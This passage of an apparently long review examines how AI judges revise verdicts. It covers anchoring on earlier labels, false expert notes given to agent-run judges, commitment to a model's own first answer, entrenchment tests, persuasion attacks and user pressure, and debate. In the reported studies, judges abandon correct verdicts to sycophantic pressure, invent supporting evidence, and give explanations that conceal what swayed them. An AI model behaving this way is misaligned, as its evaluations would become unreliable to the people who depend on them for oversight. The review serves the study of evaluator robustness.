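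Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages that a company had to check for prohibited content. People had sorted the messages into three classes, and an older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 rechecked those 222, it corrected 21.6 percent with the classifier's label hidden and 11.3 percent with the label shown. Anchoring explains only some of the uncorrected errors, because GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the classifier 66 percent of the time even when the label was hidden.

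For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without one. Some of these switches could be reasonable. If a classifier is right half the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other two classes, its label should double the odds of the class it names against either alternative. That is enough to reverse a verdict only when the judge is nearly undecided.

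### False notes to judges that can check the work

An earlier verdict should matter less to a judge that can inspect the work itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and open files after an AI agent had finished a task. Each judge evaluated every run three times without a note, then three more times with a note that contradicted its majority verdict. According to the note, a domain expert had reviewed the run and determined "with confidence" that the agent had left some requirements unmet, or that it had met them all. Programs supplied with the tasks were used to check whether the judge's majority verdict or the one in the note was correct.

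In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. Without a note about the outcome, the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the run with a score of 0.99. With a false note that the run had failed, it still confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but it gave a score of 0.70 and failed the run.

Across four judges and five sets of tasks, false notes led judges to reverse up to 40 percent of the verdicts they had got right on their own. Every judge reversed some correct verdicts on every set. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one correct verdict in ten. Judges were generally harder to mislead on software repairs, which came with tests they could run, than on file-management tasks.

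The judges could not know that the notes were false, so some of these reversals may have been reasonable. Suppose a judge's own checks give odds of 99 to 1 that a run succeeded, and confident experts are right nine times in ten. A confident expert's note that the run failed should lower the odds to 11 to 1, and the judge should still pass the run. If the checks gave odds of only 4 to 1, the same note should reverse the verdict. The reversal in the database case is harder to defend, because the judge had found every row in place and the note named no specific fault.

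The judges' written reasoning gives better evidence that they deferred too much. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three language models compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without a note. In 67 percent of the cases for Claude Sonnet and 75 percent for Claude Opus, the judge investigated about as thoroughly as it had without the note and stated the right conclusion in its own words, then reversed it to match the note. The two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, more often stopped investigating once they found something that fitted the note, or invented evidence to support it. These shares are approximate because the panelists were language models that knew the right answers, and one was Opus itself.

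For both Claude judges, verdicts that took more steps were more likely to be overturned (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). The correlations were negative for the open-weight judges. Difficult runs take more steps and also leave more doubt, so the positive correlations do not show that investigating made the Claude judges worse.

To learn which notes had the most influence, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check failed runs against a fixed list of possible faults. It marked many more faults as present when the note included a claim that they were there than when it included only a request to check. Notes from a domain expert had more effect than notes from another language model, and notes with "definitely" had more effect than notes with "might". A note with a named source but no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. This is partly good updating, because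 a confident expert's claim is better evidence than a hesitant model's. Sonnet evidently distinguished strong testimony from weak, but it gave testimony too much weight relative to its own checks.

On four of the five sets of tasks, false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success did. The exception was the software repairs, where the agent had usually left tests that passed.

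A judge's explanation does not always reveal this influence. *The Silent Judge* describes an experiment that attached invented sources and dates to answers. The judges favoured answers attributed to an expert over those labelled as human or machine-written, and answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950. Their explanations almost never mentioned the labels, and instead gave the content as the reason for the verdict.

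### A model's own first answer

Measuring how committed a model is to its own answer requires comparing its behaviour when it can and cannot see that answer. This comparison is impossible with people, who remember what they said. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) made it with language models answering factual questions. A judge that has already given a verdict in a conversation is in much the same position, although these models were not acting as judges.

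In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible answers to questions about the latitude of cities, and the researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. A second prompt then either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". The same prompt also included advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent. This adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of these conditions.

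Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. The table breaks this down by advice. Its last column compares Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence Bayes' theorem would give. A positive number means Gemma was too confident.

| Advice | First answer | Answers changed | Confidence above or below the ideal |
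|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | About 12% | 0.00 |
| None | Visible | 0% | +0.21 |
| Agrees | Hidden | Almost 0% | +0.05 |
| Agrees | Visible | 0% | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85% | −0.30 |
| Disagrees | Visible | 39% | +0.09 |

The clearest result comes from the comparison without advice. When Gemma could see its first answer, it never changed it, and its confidence was 0.21 above the ideal, even though seeing the answer gave it no new information. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right, and it changed 12 percent of its answers only because of random sampling and differences in the prompt.

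Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule says it should. Suppose Gemma is 80 percent confident and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees. Dividing its odds of 4 to 1 by 0.7/0.3 gives 1.71 to 1, or 63 percent confidence, so Gemma should keep its answer. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 37 percent, and it would switch. Agreement raised its confidence by 1.10 times as much as it should have, which is close to the ideal.

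Visible answers and opposing advice pushed Gemma's confidence in opposite directions. When both were present, its confidence was only 0.09 above the ideal because the two errors partly cancelled. Kumaran and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on human preferences may have taught models to defer to criticism. If so, this would also be relevant to how judges respond to pushback from users.

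The researchers tested other explanations for Gemma's commitment to its first answer. Gemma did not seem to be copying the visible answer without looking at the question again. In an easy task about which of two numbers was even, it changed 74.5 percent of the wrong answers that the researchers had substituted for its own, but only 8.8 percent of the answers it had actually given. The effect also did not seem to come from giving more weight to text in the input than to knowledge in the model's weights, since it was just as large with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.

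The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different language model. Gemma then changed 33.2 percent of visible answers and 31.3 percent of hidden ones. This suggests that Gemma was committed to the answer because the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. In the anchoring experiment, scores influenced the judges even though other sources had supplied them, but differences between the tasks may explain this. A latitude is a matter of fact, while whether a story deserves a 4 or a 5 is open to interpretation. The old scores also contradicted what most judges would have given, whereas the visible answer in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment was always the one Gemma had already chosen.

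GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible. GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice too, but the researchers could not check this for o1-preview because its probabilities were unavailable. DeepSeek 7B did not follow the advice at all.

Experiments without a hidden-answer condition are much weaker evidence of commitment. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 language models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Each simulated juror gave one verdict with the defendant's statement and one without it. Depending on the model, 68 to 86 percent of verdicts were equally severe in both conditions. Wu compares this with research in which about 80 percent of human jurors made up their minds after the opening remarks.

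But the two verdicts appear to have come from separate prompts, so the simulated jurors had no earlier verdict to defend. The result would then show only that the statements had little influence, and the jurors may have been right to give them little weight. The statements were emotional appeals written to support acquittal or a lesser charge, and a defendant has reason to make such an appeal whether guilty or not. When the statements did matter, they often had the opposite of the intended effect, and 15 of the 20 models gave harsher verdicts on average with the statement than without it. A test of whether first impressions persist would have jurors give a verdict, read the statement in the same conversation and vote again, then compare them with jurors whose first verdict was hidden.

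### Predicting the next update from the present belief

Reasoning from a first impression may also commit a judge to a view it never stated as a verdict. This commitment is hard to identify in a single case, because a judge that grows more confident may have found good reasons, but it can show up as a pattern over many cases.

Suppose a judge gives an 80 percent chance that a program is correct and is about to run a test. Correct programs fail this test 10 percent of the time and incorrect ones 40 percent. The judge should expect a failure with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If the program fails, the judge's belief should drop to 0.08 / 0.16, or 50 percent. If it passes, the belief should rise to 0.72 / 0.84, or about 86 percent. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is

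0.16 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.857 = 0.80

This is the belief the judge started with. The same holds for any hypothesis H and any set of possible findings e, because the probabilities of "H and e" add up to the probability of H:

Σ P(e) × P(H given e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

A rational reasoner's expected update is therefore zero. It may know that a test will change its belief, but it can't expect the change to be upward or downward on average. If it expected a rise, it should already have raised its belief. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

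He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test. They recorded a model's belief before and after a stretch of reasoning on many questions, then fitted a straight line:

update = M × prior belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, a pattern called entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 might rise to 0.94 while one that starts at 0.1 falls to 0.06. The test doesn't require known correct answers, so it also works on questions of value.

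He and colleagues tested six models on forecasts of real events, on opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and on decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. In the last task, which is closest to the work of an automated judge, the model read a paper's abstract, the reviews and the rebuttals. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in each reasoning step from 0 to 1. The table gives the slope per step when the models reasoned with no special instructions.

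| Model | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 (not significant) | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Across all runs, including those with other instructions, 51 of 54 slopes were positive. Slopes averaged 0.037 for forecasts, compared with 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. These effects are modest but can accumulate. If each step moves a belief 10 percent further from 0.5, a belief of 0.60 reaches 0.66 after five steps.

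Telling the models to think critically reduced the average slope only from 0.075 to 0.072, a change well within the margin of error. Having two copies of a model debate removed any clear sign of entrenchment in forecasting, but in paper decisions the slopes after debate were all positive and reached 0.25.

A positive slope does not always mean bad reasoning, because the test assumes that the opening beliefs are accurate on average. Suppose a model starts at 60 percent on claims that are true 80 percent of the time, and at 40 percent on claims that are true 20 percent of the time. Good reasoning would raise the first belief and lower the second, and the slope would be positive because the opening beliefs were too close to 50 percent.

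Forecasting results from He and colleagues count against this explanation. If the reasoning had been correcting excessive caution, steeper slopes should have gone with better forecasts, but combinations of model and instructions with slopes further from zero made worse forecasts. When models reasoned step by step, they did slightly better than always answering 50 percent at a slope near zero, and worse at a slope of 0.04. This is only a correlation, and He and colleagues did not establish it for paper decisions, where they suspect that the acceptance decisions are too noisy.

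### The same test with new data

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, applied the test to models that received new measurements as they worked, and found the opposite. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best combination of ingredients in tasks such as improving a protein or a chemical reaction. At each step, a model proposed a batch of experiments and then saw the results. Another language model read its reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each ingredient was to belong to the best combination.

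The slopes were negative at every step. Beliefs that started high tended to fall relative to those that started low, which means the models overreacted to the new data. Akke and colleagues conclude that this rules out entrenchment in the tasks they studied. Beliefs moved about three times as far at the first update as at later ones.

They also corrected a flaw in the original test. The researchers cannot observe a model's belief directly, so every estimate contains some error. If an estimate of the prior belief is 0.1 too high, the update that follows will seem 0.1 too low. Errors of this kind tilt the line downwards, and for a perfectly rational reasoner the measured slope approaches

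−(variance of the error) / (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the error)

In a simulation of such a reasoner, the original method gave a slope of −0.035. Akke and colleagues' method, which uses the belief from one step earlier to cancel the error, gave a slope of 0.002. Their method works only if the errors at successive steps are independent.

The correction strengthens He and colleagues' finding. Their belief ratings were noisy too, and similar noise would have lowered their slopes, so the true slopes were probably more positive than the ones they reported.

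The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The models in He and colleagues' study kept reasoning about the same question, while those in Akke and colleagues' study received new results at every step. Models probably drift towards their first impression when they have only their own reasoning to go on, and overreact when they receive new data. Similarly, Gemma became too confident when it saw its own answer but moved too far after opposing advice. A judge that writes a long critique of an essay is more like the models in He and colleagues' study, and one that reads a series of test results is more like those in Akke and colleagues'.

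Negative slopes could also occur because a model that starts out overconfident should moderate its beliefs. But the slopes were similar when the researchers replaced the chemistry with arbitrary categories such as cars and trees, where the models had no relevant knowledge to be overconfident about.

### Hiding earlier verdicts and other remedies

The most reliable way to keep an old score from influencing a judge is to leave it out of the prompt, which Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend where the workflow allows it. They also used the company's messages to test two changes to the prompt: a request to reason step by step and a warning to disregard earlier verdicts. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy with each prompt when all the labels it saw were wrong.

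| Prompt | Messages the classifier got wrong: label hidden | Label shown | Messages it got right: label hidden | Wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 11% | 76% | 68% |
| Reason step by step | 37% | 23% | 68% | 63% |
| Disregard earlier verdicts | 30% | 23% | 74% | 74% |

The warning prevented any average loss of accuracy on messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. On messages it had mislabelled, the warning and step-by-step reasoning each doubled the share that GPT-4.1 corrected when the label was visible, but GPT-4.1 still did better when the label was hidden. Neither change helped when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5. The old score lowered its rating by 0.43 points with the standard prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. With the warning, the size of the old score no longer affected the rating, so a developer who checked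 only for that effect would have wrongly concluded that the warning worked.

Hiding a judge's own earlier answer has a drawback. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, it corrected Gemma's confidence when there was no advice, but it also raised the share of answers Gemma changed after opposing advice from 39 to 85 percent. Presenting the earlier answer as another model's work removed the extra commitment, but they did not test this on judges.

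Hiding someone else's verdict can also discard useful information. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the note was right whenever the judge had been wrong on its own, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected 30 percent of its mistakes after seeing it. About a third of such corrections across the study came from better investigation. The researchers tested four remedies on Sonnet, and most reduced these corrections along with the errors.

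| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Advice distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that audits failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

Whether the instruction not to defer improves accuracy depends on how often the judge is right when it disagrees with the note. The instruction saves 13 of every 100 verdicts that the judge would get right on its own from being overturned, but it also prevents 18 corrections for every 100 that the judge would get wrong. It therefore raises accuracy if the judge is right in more than 58 percent of disagreements, since 0.13 × 0.58 is about equal to 0.18 × 0.42. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the researchers wrote the instruction knowing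 what kind of note the judge would see.

The checklist required the judge to settle the evidence before the verdict by working out the task's requirements, citing an observation for each one, and passing the run only if all of them had support. This barely reduced the number of overturned verdicts, probably because Sonnet had usually found the right evidence already and then wrongly overruled it. Requiring support for every criterion also makes it harder to pass a run, so the checklist offers little protection against a false note of failure.

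In the second pass, the model reread each failing verdict without tools and overturned it if it cited no specific observed failure. This preserved almost all the corrections but prevented few errors. The pass examined only failing verdicts, so it could not correct cases where a false note had led the judge to pass a bad run. It could also let a failing verdict stand when the cited fault was invented, because the model had no tools to check.

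Developers could instead have the judge give its probability without seeing the note, then use a short program to adjust the odds according to how often that reviewer had been right before. If the judge gave odds of 99 to 1 and a reviewer who is right nine times in ten disagreed, the result would be 11 to 1 every time. Brown and colleagues did not test this method. It would need a judge whose probabilities are accurate, and it would lose the cases where a note prompts the judge to make a check it had skipped.

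## Changing a verdict under argument or pressure

We can't tell whether a judge is open to evidence just from how often it changes its verdict when challenged, because a judge that gives in to every objection does so even more often than one that responds to evidence. We also need to know whether the first verdict was right and whether the challenge contained any evidence.

How judges respond to argument or pressure matters most for those that take part in conversations, such as an automated moderator that hears appeals. Most automated judges give one verdict and never receive a reply, and a scalar reward model cannot hold a conversation.

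### When a change of verdict is an improvement

The table shows what a good judge does in each case. A user might challenge a verdict with evidence, such as a failed test, or without evidence, by saying only that they disagree.

| First verdict | Challenge with evidence | Challenge without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Usually keep it, with less confidence if the evidence counts against it | Keep it |
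| Wrong | Change it if the evidence is strong enough | Keep it, unless rechecking the work reveals the mistake |

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, use the term selective updating for correcting errors while keeping correct answers. Suppose two judges each give 100 pass-or-fail verdicts and get 80 right. Users then challenge every verdict, and each judge changes 20.

| | Right verdicts changed | Wrong verdicts changed | Right afterwards |
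|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 | 16 | 92 |
| Judge B | 16 | 4 | 68 |

Both judges change their verdicts equally often, but only Judge A becomes more accurate. Judge B changes a fifth of its right verdicts and a fifth of its wrong ones, as it would if it chose which verdicts to change at random. It started with four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones, so these changes make it less accurate.

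More generally, suppose a judge is right with probability a, and challenges make it change a fraction c of its wrong verdicts and a fraction h of its right ones. If there are only two possible verdicts, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × c − a × h

Changing verdicts makes a judge more accurate overall only if c / h is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the judge's initial accuracy, c is the probability that it changes a wrong verdict, and h is the probability that it changes a right one. This threshold rises with accuracy, so a more accurate judge has to be more selective. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time must be more than four times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one.

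### Nine judges under increasing pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine language models on seven kinds of judgement, such as whether a response was safe or whether a person had written a text. The models made each judgement once as a two-way verdict and once as a rating from 1 to 5, which gave 14 tasks. For ratings, only a move of two or more points counted as a change.

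Before applying any pressure, the researchers reran the judges, added random characters to the prompt and swapped the order of arguments. This changed only 2 to 9 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge.

The researchers then challenged the verdicts in conversations of up to ten turns. In the scripted conversations, they expressed mild doubt, gave a counter-argument, claimed that an expert disagreed, falsely claimed that several reviewers disagreed, or cycled through all four. At the highest level of pressure, another language model wrote each new challenge in response to the judge's last reply. The table gives the percentage of two-way verdicts that changed, averaged over the nine judges.

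| Task | Mild doubt | Counter-argument | False consensus | Adaptive persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 19 | 14 | 25 | 69 |
| Safety (WildGuard) | 28 | 18 | 29 | 70 |
| Safety (AEGIS) | 33 | 21 | 31 | 79 |
| Harmfulness (HH-RLHF) | 19 | 14 | 44 | 74 |
| Hedging in political answers | 12 | 30 | 54 | 64 |
| Refusal of political requests | 27 | 36 | 69 | 68 |
| Human or AI authorship (MAGE) | 41 | 44 | 71 | 77 |

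According to the paper's abstract, judges changed 25 to 71 percent of verdicts under scripted pressure. Those figures match the lowest and highest task averages in the false-consensus column. The range therefore describes how much tasks differed under false consensus, the strongest scripted pressure, and not the spread between judges or the effect of objections in general. Mild doubt changed 12 to 41 percent of verdicts.

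The abstract also gives a range of 62 to 91 percent for the adaptive persuader, which matches the results for ratings from 1 to 5. In that range, a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuading models overturned it. About half of the verdicts had changed by the tenth turn of an average conversation with a persuader.

Judges were least stable when deciding whether a person or an AI had written a text, perhaps because they can only infer authorship from style. Every judge's stability varied by task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 83 percent of its harmfulness ratings, averaged over all levels of pressure, but only 12.5 percent of its two-way verdicts on hedging.

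A false consensus may be a reasonable cause for doubt if the judge cannot know that it is false. If three independent reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time, their agreement gives a likelihood ratio of about 13, which is enough to overturn odds of 9 to 1. Changing a verdict because of mild doubt is harder to defend, since mild doubt gives no reason. Yet on the four safety and toxicity tasks, it changed more two-way verdicts than a counter-argument did. Perhaps the counter-argument gave the judge something specific to rebut.

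The answer format also affected the direction in which judges changed their verdicts. When they changed a two-way verdict, they moved more often towards the stricter answer, but when they changed a rating on a 1-to-5 scale, they moved more often towards the lenient end. The items were the same in both formats, so the content of the items and arguments cannot fully explain the direction.

The researchers had chosen borderline cases, on which scripted pressure changed 18 to 29 percent of two-way verdicts. On an ordinary sample from WildGuard, it changed 12 to 20 percent. The adaptive persuader changed about 70 percent of verdicts in both sets. Verdicts were also less stable on items where the nine judges had disagreed before any pressure. This disagreement predicted changes better than whether a single judge repeated its verdict when asked again.

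When judges changed their verdicts, they moved away from the right answer 56 to 63 percent of the time under scripted pressure and 70 percent of the time with the adaptive persuader. *Jagged Judges* concludes that the judges' tendency to give in outweighed any accurate reassessment. The pressure did more harm than good, but the judges may still have been somewhat selective about which verdicts they changed. If, for example, 80 percent of their first verdicts were right, changing verdicts at random would make 80 percent of the changes harmful. Measuring their selectivity would require separate rates of change for right and wrong verdicts.

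### Right and wrong verdicts after a challenge

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, measured these rates separately. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose between two answers to each of 100 prompts and counted a verdict as right if it matched a human preference. When asked again or neutrally invited to reconsider, the judges changed only 2 of 400 verdicts.

The researchers then argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected. The judges reversed 49 percent of their verdicts overall, and 74 percent when the challenge appealed to authority. They reversed 54 percent of their wrong verdicts and 45 percent of their right ones, a ratio of 1.2. Because 68 percent of their first verdicts had been right, they would have had to reverse wrong verdicts at more than twice the rate of right ones to become more accurate. Of the reversals, 64 percent replaced a right verdict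 with a wrong one.

The results differed in a balanced version of the test, in which Dutta and Moharir chose the answer each challenge would favour without regard to the judge's verdict. About half of the challenges therefore supported the verdict. The judges changed 19 percent of their verdicts, but the challenges did not make them more likely to choose the favoured answer. They chose it 49 percent of the time after a challenge and 51 percent after a neutral request.

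These figures imply that the judges abandoned about a fifth of their verdicts whether the challenge opposed or supported them. The judges seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to the content of the challenge. Opposing challenges reversed 49 percent of verdicts in the one-sided test but only about 18 percent in the balanced one. The reason for this difference is unclear, so the higher figure needs replication.

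Nee and colleagues compared ten models on factual multiple-choice questions. The models were answering questions rather than judging other systems, but the study treated right and wrong first answers separately. A simulated user suggested a wrong option when the model's first answer was right, and the correct option when it was wrong. The researchers defined selectivity as the share of wrong answers the model corrected minus the share of right answers it abandoned.

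The last column of the table gives the accuracy each model would have if a user opposed every answer this way, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Selectivity (points) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 80% | 72 | 83% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48% | 100% | 52 | 73% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 71% | 46 | 79% | 74% |
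| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 32% | 28 | 79% | 83% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 | 69% | 32% |
| Gemma3-4B | 50% | 36% | −14 | 65% | 45% |

SmolLM3-3B corrected all of its errors, but only because it accepted every suggestion, right or wrong. It would have scored perfectly on a test that offered only correct suggestions. GPT-4o-mini kept two thirds of its errors. Gemma3-4B was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

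The selectivity score can be misleading because it doesn't account for how often the model was right to begin with. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored much higher than GPT-4o-mini, but it would lose about 8 points of accuracy if a user opposed every answer, while GPT-4o-mini would gain about 4.

The users' suggestions contained no reasons, so a model could only use information it already had to tell good suggestions from bad ones. GPT-4o was probably less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, or identified the correct option once the user named it. Selective updating therefore does not always require new evidence, because a model's first answer may not use all the information the model has.

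The effect of citing an authority also varied by model. Gemma3-4B abandoned correct answers 37 percentage points more often when the user cited an authority than when the user only expressed doubt, while Qwen3-4B showed almost no difference.

### Telling relevant information from irrelevant

A challenge can contain new facts and still give no reason to change a conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests models on such challenges with puzzles about general rules and their exceptions. The puzzles use invented words so that models cannot rely on facts learned in training.

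For example, a puzzle might state that members of an invented species normally sing and that Atool is a member. If the model then reads that Atool is an exception, it should withdraw its conclusion that Atool sings. If it reads instead that Atool has blue feathers, it should keep that conclusion. Some irrelevant updates are worded negatively to test whether models react to wording instead of meaning. Because the puzzles follow formal rules, a program can compute the correct conclusion after every update.

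The puzzles were difficult for some strong models. GPT-5.1, for example, gave the right conclusion on 64 percent of the easier exception puzzles and 55 percent of the harder ones. Nearly all nine models were more accurate after evidence that supported their current conclusion than after evidence that contradicted it. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

The difference in accuracy alone is weak evidence of such a bias. Supporting evidence requires no change, so a model that ignored every update would get every supporting case right and every contradicting case wrong. But several models correctly classified an update as weakening the conclusion and then failed to revise it, so their error evidently came after recognising the contrary evidence.

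### The case for a persuadable judge

A judge that never changed its verdict would avoid harmful reversals, but it would also keep all its errors. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* explains why this is unacceptable in law. A right to a hearing means little if nothing a party says could change the decision, and a judge who hears both sides is more likely to reach the right answer. But the decision should depend on the merits of the case, not on which side has the better advocate.

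The study tested this with 15 cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge configurations, using some of the same models and some others, then decided the cases. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so having better cases could not explain why an advocate won more than half of them. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge.

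Some of this influence may be legitimate, because a better argument can raise a point that the judge had missed. Advocates that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case beat otherwise identical advocates that had not in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. This suggests that legal content had some effect on the judges' decisions. It is harder to say whether the judges favoured the better arguments overall, because two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100.

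A judge can seem independent but still be easy to sway. GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, was among the judges least affected by which advocate argued each side, probably because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. But when it received only an argument against its first decision, it changed that decision 82 percent of the time. It also changed its conclusion more often than any other judge when the researchers reversed the order of the parties.

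### Stubborn towards a document, pliable towards a speaker

Judges often override references and policies that contradict what they learned in training, yet they also change their verdicts under pressure from users who offer little evidence. A judge can do both because, under the odds rule, each piece of evidence has its own likelihood ratio. The judge can set the ratio too low for a reference or policy and too high for a user's objection.

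The same judge can revise too little on strong evidence and too much on weak evidence. Suppose it gives odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is right, then sees a contradicting reference from a source that is wrong one time in fifty. This should divide the odds by about 50, but the judge divides them by 2 and keeps its verdict at 2 to 1. In a separate conversation that starts at the same odds, a user disagrees without giving a reason. This should divide the odds by about 1.2, but the judge divides them by 5 and reverses its verdict at 0.8 to 1.

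Different parts of training could cause these errors. The judge may have learned facts that contradict the reference, while training on human preferences may have taught it to defer to criticism.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* makes a closer comparison by presenting the same kind of argument in two settings. Each judge first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone. The researchers then asked it again in a fresh prompt that included an argument for the other side. In a separate test, they showed the judge its first decision and presented the argument as a user's reply. The table shows how often the judges changed their decisions.

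| Judge | Argument supplied with the case | Argument as a reply to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 93% | 69% |

All four Claude configurations changed their decisions far more often when the argument came as a reply than when it was part of the case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its decisions when the argument was in the case but reversed more than half in conversation. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B changed their decisions more often when the argument was in the case. A judge's resistance to arguments in documents therefore doesn't predict its resistance to arguments from users, and developers need to test both.

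The conversational setting showed the judge its own decision, which can make a model more committed to that decision, and presented the argument as coming from a user, which can make a model more likely to give in. The table shows only the combined effect of these two changes. To separate their effects, researchers could keep the judge's decision visible in both conditions and vary only whether the argument appears in a third-party document or in the user's message.

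### Debates before judges who already have a view

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their judges. Two systems argue for opposite answers, in the hope that the true answer will be easier to defend. Debate is harder to make work if the judge already trusts one side. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people evaluate answers from an AI system they expect to be right.

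In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers, with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw short arguments that a language model had written for each answer. This half was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for people who did not see the arguments and 75 percent for GPT-3.5 on its own. The arguments may have helped a little, but people who saw them did no better than if they had accepted GPT-3.5's answers.

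The main experiment tested whether research could correct people's trust in a model, without any debate. The 106 participants saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They knew the answers were usually right and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received research questions from GPT-4, which did not improve their overall accuracy. Both groups were right about as often as GPT-4, which answered 75 percent of the questions correctly.

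After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Some said they had found nothing that contradicted the model. This can justify slightly more confidence. If research exposes one in five wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, then finding nothing should raise the odds that an answer is right from 3 to 1 to 3.75 to 1.

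Research that exposes a mistake should lower confidence in the answer sharply. If people update well, evidence should therefore reduce the average log odds they give to wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues found that the average rose, which is consistent with confirmation bias. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and easily found sources on those questions may have misled people without expert knowledge.

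## How much evidence it takes to move a learned judgement

Under the odds rule, the amount of evidence needed to move a learned judgement depends on the prior and on the strength of each finding. A judge that starts at 19 to 1 should drop below even odds after three independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 4, but only after seventeen with a ratio of 1.2. If it starts at 10,000 to 1, it should need seven of the stronger findings. For language models, the amount also depends on the form in which the evidence arrives and the wording of the question, both of which an ideal reasoner would ignore.

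The experiments on these effects tested language models that made forecasts, estimated probabilities or chose between options. None tested a deployed reward model, although one included a classifier with a similar scoring layer. The models received the evidence in context, with their weights fixed, so the findings apply most directly to automated judges whose weights are also fixed.

### Updates measured in decibans

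Likelihood ratios are easier to combine on a logarithmic scale, where they add. Evidence measured in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a finding with a ratio of 10 is worth 10 decibans, and one with a ratio of 4 is worth about 6. Odds of 19 to 1 are 12.8 decibans from even odds.

Decibans also measure how far a model has moved. A model that goes from 50 to 80 percent has multiplied its odds by 4, and one that goes from 95 to 83 percent has divided them by 4. Both have moved 6 decibans, although the first changed its probability by 30 points and the second by 12.

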